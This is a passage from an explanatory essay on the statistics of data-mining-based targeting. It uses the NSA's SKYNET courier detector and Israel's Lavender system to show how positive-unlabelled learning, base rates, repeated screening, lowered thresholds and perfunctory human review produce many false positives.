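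But there were only seven couriers, so a change in one or two scores could explain either movement. A detector that caught four of the seven, for example, might catch anywhere from about 20% to 90% of couriers in general, and even that range holds only if the seven were a random draw from all couriers.

### Are the known cases typical?

The NSA had a few confirmed cases, a mass of unchecked ones and no confirmed negatives, which is a common position. Learning from data like this is called positive-unlabelled learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have. Someone with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy, or may never have seen a doctor about it. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, an Israeli military system that scores people in Gaza,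 or a tool built on the same technology, also learns this way.

The easiest approach is to treat every unlabelled case as a negative, as the NSA analysts did with their random phones. A detector trained like this predicts whether a case has a label, which is different from whether it is a positive. Most methods connect the two by assuming that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Every courier, whatever their habits, would then have had the same chance *c* of becoming known to the agency, and for a phone with features *x*:

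Pr(labelled | *x*) = *c* × Pr(courier | *x*)

Since *c* is the same for everyone, the phones most likely to have a label are also the ones most likely to belong to couriers. The ranking is therefore correct even though undiscovered couriers were marked innocent in the training data. If *c* is known, dividing a phone's probability of having a label by *c* gives the probability that it belongs to a courier.

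When the assumption fails, the detector can rank phones in the wrong order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the phones with travel pattern A and 10% of the phones with pattern B belong to couriers. If the agency knows one in ten of the couriers in each group, then 4% of the A phones and 1% of the B phones have labels, and the detector correctly ranks A above B. Now suppose the B couriers are careless, so the agency knows half of them but only one in twenty of the A couriers. Then 2% of the A phones and 5% of the B phones have labels, and the detector ranks B above A, although an A phone is still four times as likely to belong to a courier. Scanning more phones would not correct this, because the extra phones have no labels either.

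*Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) describes the assumption in terms of subtypes. If the known positives are 30% one subtype and 70% another, the assumption can hold when the undiscovered positives have the same mix, but not when they are 80% the first subtype and 20% the second. The seven courier phones seem to have included at least two subtypes, and nobody could know the mix among couriers the agency hadn't found.

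There is good reason to doubt that the seven were typical. The NSA knew about them because something had given them away, and a courier who used phones more carefully would be less likely to end up in the training data. Bekker and Davis show that this sort of bias doesn't change the ranking if a positive's chance of being known rises steadily with how clearly its features mark it as a positive, as when doctors are more likely to diagnose a disease with obvious symptoms. This may be partly true of couriers, but it is not true in the invented example, where the agency mostly finds the careless ones.

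Statisticians have developed ways to check for the bias and correct it. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a test that compares the real labels with artificial labels generated to satisfy the assumption. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PUe*, build on earlier work that gives more weight to the kinds of positive less likely to become known. In the invented example, each known A courier would count as twenty and each known B courier as two, which restores the correct 40% and 10%.

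The correction raised the accuracy of four standard methods by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points on images of handwritten digits, but by less than 2 points on data about Alzheimer's disease. It requires an estimate of how likely each kind of positive is to become known, and Wang and colleagues warn that the result can be badly off when that estimate is wrongly close to zero. An analyst would have very little basis for such an estimate with only seven known couriers. If the agency had never found a particular kind of courier, the correction would have no example of that kind to give more weight to.

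Precision is hard to measure even when the known positives are typical. The miss rate is easy to estimate, because it should be close to the share of known positives that the detector misses. But an unlabelled phone that the detector flags could belong to an undiscovered courier or to someone innocent. To work out the precision, an analyst needs to know roughly how many couriers there are. A short list of known couriers doesn't settle this, because it could mean either that couriers are rare or that the agency is bad at finding them. A real user also lacks confirmed negatives, but many published methods rely on them when choosing between versions of a model, as *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out.

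### The bureau chief

The analysts also ran their detectors on all 55 million phones. They thought the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide shows his photograph and his number on a US terrorism watch list. It describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

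Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had spent his career reporting on militants, and had interviewed bin Laden several times and received some of his taped messages for broadcast. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), he pointed out that he published every interview and lived openly in Islamabad, where US officials could have asked him about his work. The press-freedom group CPJ (2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. A reporter who covers militants may well travel and use a phone much as a courier does.

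The Intercept notes that the watch-list number suggests the government already had a file on Zaidan before the detector flagged him, though the slides give no evidence for calling him a member of al-Qaeda. In *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) argue that the result was partly right, because a journalist who had interviewed bin Laden certainly was "linked" to al-Qaeda, though not in the sense of working towards its aims. They doubt that even a very accurate classifier could infer the difference from such data.

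Whether Zaidan's phone was a false positive depends on the NSA's goal. If the goal was to find al-Qaeda's couriers, the phone was a false positive, assuming that his denial is true. But it was an understandable choice if the NSA wanted phones that might lead to al-Qaeda's leaders. Bin Laden himself warned in a letter of May 2010 that someone might be monitoring journalists without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", or might hide a tracking chip in their belongings before a meeting. The detector measured how closely a phone's use resembled that of the known couriers, and people had to decide what followed from the resemblance. A high score could be a reason to watch someone's phone without being a reason to call him a member of al-Qaeda, let alone to attack him.

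### Counting phones already under surveillance

The analysts couldn't check whether the top-scoring phones in the full scan belonged to couriers, so they counted how many were "tasked", meaning the NSA had already selected them for surveillance. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were tasked, including 6 of the top 100. Picking active Pakistani phones at random would have produced an average of 0.64 tasked phones in 500 and 0.13 in 100. With the forest trained on only the seven couriers, there were 5 in the top 500 and 1 in the top 100. According to one slide, the 21 tasked phones suggest "we're on the right track".

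Six out of 100 is about 46 times what chance would produce, so the scores were evidently related to what had made the NSA suspicious of people. But that suspicion covered much more than couriers. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list included people with supposed ties to the Taliban, members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist", all of whom counted as successes for a courier detector.

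Some of the 21 might have been phones from the training data. The NSA was probably already watching its seven known couriers, and perhaps many of the phones its reports mentioned in connection with couriers. A forest will usually give high scores to the examples it was trained on. The slides don't show whether the analysts removed the training phones before counting. If they didn't, some of the improvement from 5 to 21 could have come from finding the added phones again.

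The count also doesn't show whether any of the other 479 phones belonged to couriers, although the purpose of the project was to find new ones. An undiscovered courier and a travelling cloth merchant would both have counted as untasked. A detector that found only people the NSA was already watching would have got a perfect score and been of no use. The analysts presented the "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" as a discovery (a selector is an identifier such as a phone number), but they had trained the forest to find such patterns. They would have learned more from evidence outside the phone records, such as an informant's report on a sample of the 479.

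### Criticism of the test, and the replies

The slides drew wider attention in early 2016, when Ars Technica published a critical analysis under a headline suggesting that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Its main expert was Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which applies statistics to human rights violations. In remarks quoted in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Ball said there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on. He added that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was worthless.

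The NSA held out each courier in turn, so it didn't test the forest on couriers it had been trained on. The analysts also trained the forest on 100,000 random phones and reported results on 100,000 test phones, but the slides don't make clear whether these were different phones. A forest that has learned to treat a particular phone as innocent will tend to give that phone a low score. If the two sets were the same, the false positive rates of 0.18% and 0.008% would be too low, perhaps by a lot. The analysts may well have used a fresh sample, which would have been easy to get from the 55 million phones available.

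In a more measured comment to SC Magazine, Ball called the random forest a good algorithm but said that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. The criticism that the data were unrepresentative is the hardest to answer, because holding out one of the seven couriers only tests whether it resembles the other six. If all seven came to the NSA's attention in a similar way, they could resemble one another closely and still be unlike most couriers, and the test would not detect this.

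One reply to Ball's criticisms is that the analysts called their results preliminary, wrote that much remained to be done, and said that the number of tasked phones near the top was "hopefully indicative" of the detector performing well in practice. The criticisms would be far more serious for a system in daily use than for an experiment. No public document shows what the NSA did next, and the agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results.

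A second reply is that no public evidence connects a SKYNET score directly to a strike. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was not talking about SKYNET specifically. Popular Science notes that the government doesn't seem to have treated every match as a threat, since drones killed thousands of people in Pakistan, far fewer than SKYNET could have flagged by mistake. The slides mention only surveillance, where a false positive invades someone's privacy but doesn't by itself kill anyone.

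Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also considers it unlikely that the US selected targets with such a programme alone. It suggests that officials more probably combined metadata analysis with informants and other intelligence. It says there is no particular reason for the law to treat a computer's output differently from an informant's report, since informants make mistakes too. The important question is how much weight officials give to each, which the US has not disclosed. The article warns that officials who rely on such scores may gradually come to treat a person's associations as proof of direct participation in hostilities.

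## Why an accurate profile can flag mostly the wrong people

The better of the NSA's two random forests caught half of the known couriers while wrongly flagging only 8 in every 100,000 other phones. But the agency was searching 55 million phones, so even that low rate would mean wrongly flagging about 4,400. Whether most of the flagged phones belong to couriers depends on how many couriers there are to find.

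### Counting the flagged phones

Nobody outside the NSA knows how many al-Qaeda couriers used phones in Pakistan in 2012, and the agency probably didn't know either. Suppose there were 1,000, with one phone each. At a 50% miss rate, either forest flags 500 of those phones. The forest trained on the seven couriers alone has a false positive rate of 0.18%, so it also flags about 99,000 other phones. Its precision is 500 out of 99,500, or about 0.5%. The better forest flags only 4,400 other phones, so its precision is about 10%.

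| Assumed number of couriers | False positive rate | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 500 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1% |

Both courier numbers are assumptions. If there were only 100 couriers, precision would fall roughly tenfold even with the same detector. The figure of 4,400 is also rough because it comes from about eight phones in a test sample of 100,000. A true rate between about 3 and 16 in 100,000 could easily have produced eight, which would mean between 1,900 and 8,700 phones in the full scan.

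The larger figure circulated widely in 2016. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reported that the error rate could mean about 99,000 mislabelled people, and Hosni and Vulpiani later repeated the number. It is correct for that forest at that threshold, but the slides don't show that the analysts flagged every phone above it, and in the full scan they looked at the top 500. A column in The Reasoner, *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016), attributes SKYNET's errors to an elementary probability mistake, but adds that many people doubted the whole NSA could have missed it, and that the leak might show only part of the story.

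A stricter cut-off should raise precision, though the NSA's test was too small to show by how much. The top 500 of 55 million phones is one phone in 110,000, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about one phone that scored that high. Phones also rank higher in the test than they would in the full scan. If nine of the 100,000 test phones outscored a courier's phone, about 5,000 would outscore it in the full scan, and it would miss the top 500.

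### Bayes' rule

The calculation behind the table is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged case belongs to the intended set. Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate (one minus the miss rate) and *f* the false positive rate. Then:

precision = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that the profile flags correctly, and the bottom is the share that it flags, correctly or not.

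The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of cases inside the intended set with the number outside it. With 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, the odds that a random phone belongs to a courier are 1 to about 55,000. Flagging keeps a share *h* of the couriers and a share *f* of everyone else, so:

odds after a match = base-rate odds × (*h* / *f*)

For the better forest, *h*/*f* is 0.5 divided by 0.00008, or 6,250, so a match multiplies the odds that a phone belongs to a courier by 6,250. But those odds started at 1 to 55,000, so they end at about 1 to 9, and about nine in ten flagged phones still belong to someone else. For a flagged phone to have an even chance of being a courier's, the ratio would have to be 55,000. A forest that caught half the couriers would then need a false positive rate of 1 in 110,000.

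Improving the hit rate can't close a gap this large. The forest already catches half of the couriers, so catching all of them without flagging more innocent people would only double the odds that a flagged person is a courier. The false positive rate can fall much further, and each tenfold reduction improves those odds tenfold.

People often ignore the base rate when they judge evidence, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

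### Intruders and hijackers

Axelsson wrote about software that monitors a computer network for intrusions. Axelsson's example is a small network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even software that never missed an intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so about 2% of its alarms would be real.

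One security officer might have time to check 102 alarms, but Axelsson expects the officer to stop checking them. Studies of power station and factory operators suggest that most stop trusting an alarm well before its error rate gets that high, though nobody had yet run such experiments on computer security. If Axelsson is right, low precision also leads to misses, because the officer ignores the real alarms along with the false ones.

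Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Harper, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, made the same argument about terrorism in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They cite a calculation that a 99% accurate system searching nearly 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 would flag about 3 million people as potential terrorists.

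They also describe a real attempt by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Days after the September 11 attacks, he searched its records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. Of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous, five were hijackers.

Jonas and Harper call this a false positive rate of more than 99%, meaning that more than 99% of the people on the list were not hijackers. The list's precision was therefore about 0.4%. But "false positive rate" usually means the share of innocent people who are flagged, which here was 1,195 out of nearly 300 million, or about 0.0004%. The list looks useless by the first measure and almost perfect by the second. An "error rate" quoted for a targeting system, such as the 10% reported for Lavender, is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear which measure is meant.

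A person on Asher's list was about 66,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as a random American. The list would have been useful to an investigator with no other leads, although arresting everyone on it would have been indefensible. But as Jonas and Harper point out, Asher made the list after the attackers and their methods were known, so it is weak evidence of what a similar search could have found on 10 September.

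### Why extra features help less than they seem to

Adding features to a profile could overcome a low base rate if the features were unrelated to one another, both among couriers and among everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of couriers' phones but only 5% of other phones connect to an unusually large number of cell towers. This feature multiplies the odds that a phone belongs to a courier by 10. If the same percentages applied to regular travel between Peshawar and Lahore, having both features would multiply the odds by 100. Five such features would multiply them by 100,000, so starting odds of 1 to 55,000 would become almost 2 to 1.

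But travelling between distant cities is one of the main reasons a phone connects to many towers, whether its owner is carrying messages or cloth. Suppose that, among people with the first feature, 80% of couriers and 40% of everyone else also have the second. The second feature then only doubles the odds that someone is a courier, and the two together multiply the odds by 20, a fifth of what multiplying their separate figures suggested. A new feature improves the odds only to the extent that it distinguishes couriers from other people who already match the earlier features.

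Occasionally a correlation between features means that a profile flags fewer innocent people. Most people who travel widely probably also make a lot of calls, so a phone that travels widely but never makes a call could be rarer among innocent people than the separate percentages for each feature imply.

The NSA's figure of 0.008% already accounts for correlations between features, because the analysts measured it for the whole random forest instead of multiplying separate percentages. Still, an 81st feature computed from the same phone records would probably have added little. An informant's report might have added much more, because the calling patterns that make a merchant look like a courier wouldn't necessarily mislead an informant who knows the merchant.

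Extra features can even do harm when analysts have no known cases to learn from and look only for unusual behaviour. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), by an expert committee that advised the US government, explains that the more characteristics analysts consider together, the more likely a person's combination is to look unusual. For example, if an analyst measures 80 unrelated features and flags the most extreme 1% of people on each, about 55% of people will be flagged at least once.

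### When to investigate and when to act

A precision of 10% may be good or bad, depending on what the principal does to the people flagged. Let *p* be the probability that a particular case belongs to the intended set. Let *W* be the harm of wrongly acting against someone outside it, and *M* the harm of missing someone inside it. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W* and leaving the person alone has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is better when:

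*p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Suppose an analyst can study a phone's records, and the principal considers studying an innocent person's records a fiftieth as bad as overlooking a courier. The analyst should then study any phone with more than about a 2% chance of belonging to a courier. On average, phones on a list with 10% precision easily meet this standard, but phones on the table's list with 1% precision don't.

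A list that is sensible for choosing phones to study could still be a terrible way to choose people to kill. Suppose the action is to kill the phone's owner. If killing an innocent person is as bad as leaving a courier alone, *p* must exceed 50%. If it is ten times as bad, *p* must exceed 91%. A principal who attacked everyone on the 10% list would have to believe that leaving one courier alone was at least nine times as bad as killing an innocent person.

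The 10% is an average across all flagged phones, but the rule applies to each phone individually. Phones with the highest scores probably have a better than 10% chance of belonging to a courier, and phones just above the threshold probably have a lower chance. The principal should therefore set the threshold so that the lowest-scoring flagged phone is only just worth acting on. This threshold may be well above the one at which the average looks acceptable.

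Phone data can't supply *W* and *M*. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, note that reasonable people disagree about how bad it is to cast suspicion on the innocent compared with failing to stop an attack. They also warn that a threshold chosen for a population with equal numbers of positives and negatives will be wrong when positives are rare.

Commercial users can often tolerate low precision because false positives and false negatives both do little harm. Jonas and Harper note that well over 90% of the people marketers target don't respond, and that each one costs perhaps a dollar and causes a moment's annoyance. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, gives the example of a card company that phones a customer about a payment that turns out to be genuine. Hosni and Vulpiani point out that SKYNET's lower false positive rate would be exceptionally good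 in a spam filter.

The National Research Council committee concluded that searching for patterns in data is useful mainly, and perhaps only, for deciding where to send scarce investigators. It said officials should never arrest people, search them or deny them rights because of a match alone. Investigation also exposes innocent people's private records and takes up staff. But when officials can investigate first, acting at once is harder to justify, because leaving the person alone is no longer the only alternative. An official who could watch a suspect for another week has to show that striking now is better, which is plausible only if the suspect may soon disappear or attack.

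### Screening in stages

The main reply to the base-rate argument is that nobody sensible would run one test on a whole country and act on the result. In Senate testimony answering Jonas and Harper, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepts the arithmetic. With 3,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans, a test with 99.9% accuracy would flag 2,997 terrorists and 299,997 other people. But Taipale argues that real systems start with a higher-risk group and apply several tests in turn, each only to the people flagged by the one before. Like the committee, Taipale would use the results only to guide investigation.

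The odds formula supports this. The better forest's list has 500 couriers and 4,400 others, so its base rate is about 10%, up from 1 in 55,000. Suppose informants then check every name, recognising 90% of the couriers and wrongly accusing 1% of the others. That leaves 450 couriers and 44 others, a precision of 91%. But the informants miss 50 couriers on the list, so the two stages together find only 450 of the 1,000 couriers.

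This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that instead of asking informants, an analyst looks at maps of where the phones travelled. The forest flagged these phones partly because of their travel, so most of the maps will look suspicious. If the analyst keeps 90% of the couriers and 80% of the others, the list still includes 3,520 innocent people and has a precision of 11%, so the second test has added almost nothing except the appearance of confirmation.

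Searching only within a higher-risk group can fail in a similar way. Limiting the search to a border district where couriers often travel would raise the base rate, but innocent people there may also travel much as couriers do. That would raise the false positive rate, as the NSA found when it tested its centroid detector against local phones.

Jensen and colleagues simulated a two-stage system on 1,000 groups of five people, with 2% of the groups hostile. The first stage scored each person separately, and hostile people averaged 1.5 standard deviations higher than others. The second stage replaced each score with the average for that person and their contacts. Innocent people who scored high by chance usually had low-scoring contacts, so averaging lowered their scores. The second stage did better than the first at every threshold. Another version collected contact data only around the top-scoring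 2% of people. It was somewhat less accurate but needed complete records on only about 10% of the population.

In a simplified version, averaging scores across a group reduces false positives much less when the errors are correlated. If the threshold catches half of the hostile people, scoring people separately gives a false positive rate of 6.7%. Averaging the scores of all five members of a group reduces the rate to 0.04% if their errors are unrelated, but only to 2.6% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Jensen and colleagues consider shared errors almost certain in many real cases, because members of a group resemble one another in other ways. A test that misidentifies one member of an innocent family as a militant may well misidentify the others too.

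The simulation's base rate of 2% was also high. With a hit rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.04%, precision would be about 96% in that population. Jensen and colleagues say that even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists at fewer than 1 in 10,000 people in the United States. At 1 in 10,000, the same system would have a precision of about 11%. Jensen and colleagues add that contacts don't help find someone who acts alone, and that members of a group can avoid calling or paying one another.

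Contacts are most useful when investigators already have a suspect. Taipale describes a search that starts with all frequent-flyer accounts, picks out those that two people share, and then looks for any linked to a suspected terrorist. Jonas and Harper recommend much the same thing, though they call it following leads. Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom officials added to a watch list in August 2001, bought his ticket for 11 September with the same credit card as another hijacker. Jonas and Harper also make an exception for data already known to contain many terrorists, which Taipale's earlier stages are meant to produce.

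The disagreement is over whether the early stages of a search that begins without a suspect can raise the base rate enough. Taipale cites early research that supports the design but says it needs testing in real systems. In written answers to the same committee, also titled *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Harper (2007) replied that secrecy makes it hard to tell which government programmes use data mining, let alone whether it works.

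The National Research Council committee notes that officials can estimate how often a system is wrong about the people it flags by investigating a sample of them. It is much harder to measure how many terrorists the system misses, because a sample of the people it didn't flag would probably contain none.

In the last stage, a person usually reviews the computer's choices, and this review too can repeat the mistakes of the stage before. The committee warns that reviewers, especially young and inexperienced ones, may accept whatever the computer produces because that seems safer. A reviewer who approves every name has a hit rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%, so the review doesn't change the odds that a flagged person was correctly identified.

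## How errors accumulate through repetition and lower thresholds

Armies and intelligence agencies rarely screen a population just once. They repeat the search as new data comes in, and every repetition is another chance to flag someone innocent. Suppose a profile has a false positive rate of *f* in each screening, and its mistakes in one screening have nothing to do with its mistakes in the next. The chance that it wrongly flags a particular person at least once in *n* screenings is then:

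1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If an agency screens an innocent person every week with a false positive rate of 0.1%, that person has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged within a year and about a 41% chance within ten years.

### The same people each time

Among a million innocent people, this profile would produce 1,000 wrong flags a week, or 52,000 a year. If the mistakes were independent, they would affect about 51,000 different people. But they aren't independent, because most of a person's features stay the same from one week to the next. A police officer keeps calling other police officers, and someone who shares a militant's name continues to share it.

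Intelligence officers who used Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza, told +972 Magazine (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that it sometimes wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

Suppose all the wrong flags fall on 2% of the million, and each of these 20,000 people has a 5% chance of being flagged every week. The overall false positive rate is still 0.1% a week, but within a year the profile wrongly flags about 93% of the group at least once and nobody outside it. A civil defence worker in that group who relied on the population-wide figure of 5% a year would badly underestimate the danger.

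Requiring a second flag helps much less when the same people keep being flagged by mistake. If mistakes were independent across the whole population, only about one innocent person in the million would match in two given consecutive weeks. If mistakes were confined to the group of 20,000, about 50 people would match in both weeks, even if the matches within the group were random each week. Persistent mistakes are easier to correct in one respect, because an investigator who clears a police officer can tell the agency to ignore that name in future, but the investigation has to happen before the attack.

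The false positive rate can also rise between screenings. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommended building a "target machine". He listed changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently among the features that could raise a person's score. Those habits may be fairly unusual in peacetime, but one of the magazine's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. The fighting has also displaced almost everyone in Gaza. The book doesn't name Lavender, so it isn't certain that Lavender used these features.

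### Running out of targets

Repetition also changes the population if the principal kills or arrests the people the profile flags. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of one million are in the intended set, and in each round the principal removes half of the remaining members of that set and 0.1% of everyone else.

| Round | Members removed | Others removed | Precision in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
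| 1 | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| 2 | 250 | 998 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 | 997 | 11% |
| 4 | 62 or 63 | 996 | 6% |

Nobody has altered the profile, and its miss rate and false positive rate are the same in round four as in round one. Precision falls because each round halves the number of members left to find, while the number of other people hardly changes. After four rounds the principal has removed about 940 members and nearly 4,000 others. Quoting the first round's 33% precision for the fourth round would overstate it more than fivefold.

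Recruitment can slow this decline in precision. If the group replaced its losses between rounds, precision would stay at 33%, but the principal would be no closer to finishing. An officer who used Lavender, whom the magazine calls B., expected the bombing to make recruiting much easier for Hamas in ten years.

The example assumes that different people match in each round. If everyone's score stayed the same, the first round would remove everyone above the threshold and the second would find nobody. The principal would then have to stop or lower the threshold. Suppose a system scores the same million people from 1 to 100, with these invented results:

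| Score | Members | Others | Precision in this band | Precision of the list so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 300 | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| 80–89 | 250 | 350 | 42% | 55% |
| 70–79 | 200 | 1,300 | 13% | 30% |

A principal deciding whether to lower the threshold from 80 to 70 needs the 13% figure for the lowest band, because the change adds only the 1,500 people in that band. If the principal instead demands a fixed number of new targets every day, they in effect give up control of precision, since the threshold must drop as far as needed to find that many people.

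### Lavender

Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously to +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, said the military broadened its definition of a "human target" after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people. Before the attack, the term meant a senior operative whom the military could kill at home even if civilians were present. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the person was senior, find out where he lived, and establish when he was there. After the attack, the military applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Officers could investigate a few dozen commanders one by one, but not tens of thousands of junior fighters. One of the officers, B., said Israel hadn't routinely tracked the junior fighters and didn't know who they were.

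Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns from data on known operatives, probably in much the same way as the NSA's detector learned from data on known couriers. Human Rights Watch notes that officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target.

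Lavender's training labels were loose from the start. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained the system said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. It bothered him that the team had counted civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives". A rescue worker's calls probably look more like a paramedic's than a fighter's, so training on such people made the system more likely to pick out other civilians, as the source pointed out. This is a problem even if one considers the rescue workers themselves fair targets.

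At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it 90% accurate. The military then approved its lists for general use. From then on, the sources said, their superiors expected them to treat its output much like an order, without asking why it had chosen someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people Lavender marked and alerted officers when they entered their family homes, where the air force bombed them.

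B. said the list peaked at 37,000 people but changed constantly with the threshold. "In a day without targets", he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He described continual pressure to produce more targets and said the officers had got through their existing ones very quickly.

B. also said that the number depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He could have meant lowering the threshold, which accepts weaker evidence that someone is a fighter, or widening the definition of an operative, which changes whom the military is looking for. When the definition was broad, police and civil defence staff appeared on the list. B. said it would be "a shame to waste bombs" on them because they didn't really endanger soldiers, so he at least seems not to have regarded them as intended targets. If commanders wanted to kill police officers, however, a police officer on the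 list was no mistake by their own standard, though he might well be a civilian in law.

### What the 10% measures

The widely quoted error rate of 10% comes from the manual check. The staff sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so 10% is the share of those selected who were wrongly flagged, and precision is 90%. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, calls the figure an error rate and infers that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. If the same rate applied to the full list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been on it by mistake.

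The 10% can't be a false positive rate, because 10% of more than two million civilians would be over 200,000 people wrongly flagged, several times the length of the entire list. The 3,700 mistakes imply a false positive rate of only about 0.16%, or closer to 0.7% if only adult men, perhaps a quarter of the population, count as screened.

A sample of several hundred is large enough for a fairly exact estimate. With 300 names, sampling error would put the true precision between about 86% and 93%. It is less certain what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine says in one place that the test measured "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the 10% were not members of the military wing at all. Under the first description, a civil defence worker employed by the Hamas government could have counted as correct.

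The sample also couldn't measure the precision of lists that officers made later with a lower threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military tested a list of 20,000 people, 90% of them militants. If lowering the threshold added 17,000 people, 60% of them militants, precision on the full list would fall to 76%, and the number of people wrongly listed would rise from 2,000 to 8,800.

Even when the name was correct, a strike could kill the wrong person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone unrelated, whom the military then bombed at home. In other cases, the target wasn't in the house when the bomb fell. If 90% of the names were right, 90% of those people still had their phones, and 80% of those were at home when the bomb landed, only about 65% of strikes would hit the intended person. The last two percentages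 are invented, but accuracy falls with every step that can go wrong.

Most of the people these strikes killed were not on any list. The sources said the military allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians, usually women and children. If every strike killed eleven people and 90% of the names were correct, only about one in twelve of the dead would be a militant.

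Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths from all attacks in the first six weeks, so most of the 37,000 people on the list must have survived at least that long, and the length of the list should not be read as a death toll. The number of people Israel killed because of a mistaken score is unknown.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Before authorising an attack on a junior target, officers checked that the person was male, usually by listening to a voice. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice indicated a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human". At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

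The check would catch some mistakes, such as a phone that a militant had given to his wife. If half of the wrongly flagged people were women, it would remove half of the mistakes. But it could never catch a mistake about a man, and the groups that Lavender repeatedly misclassified as militants included many men.

Human Rights Watch says such systems are dangerous partly because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too much, in part because it seems more neutral than a person's. Studies have found that people sometimes keep relying on the output even when other information contradicts it. The organisation adds that stress and pressure to produce many targets make this worse.

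B.'s account partly fits this. He said the officers did more checks at first and cut back after seeing that Lavender was usually right. A reviewer who finds that nine names in ten are correct learns that checking rarely changes anything, and may still believe this after someone lowers the threshold. B. also trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". This is a serious argument, because a grieving soldier may judge badly, but it would be stronger if anyone had compared the two on the same names.

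The sources describe the 20-second reviews as a policy, so automation bias isn't needed to explain them. Another officer defended the policy by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the staff time, and accepted that the military would sometimes attack the wrong person. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would have achieved little while their orders allowed them to check only whether the target was a man.

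### The Israeli military's account

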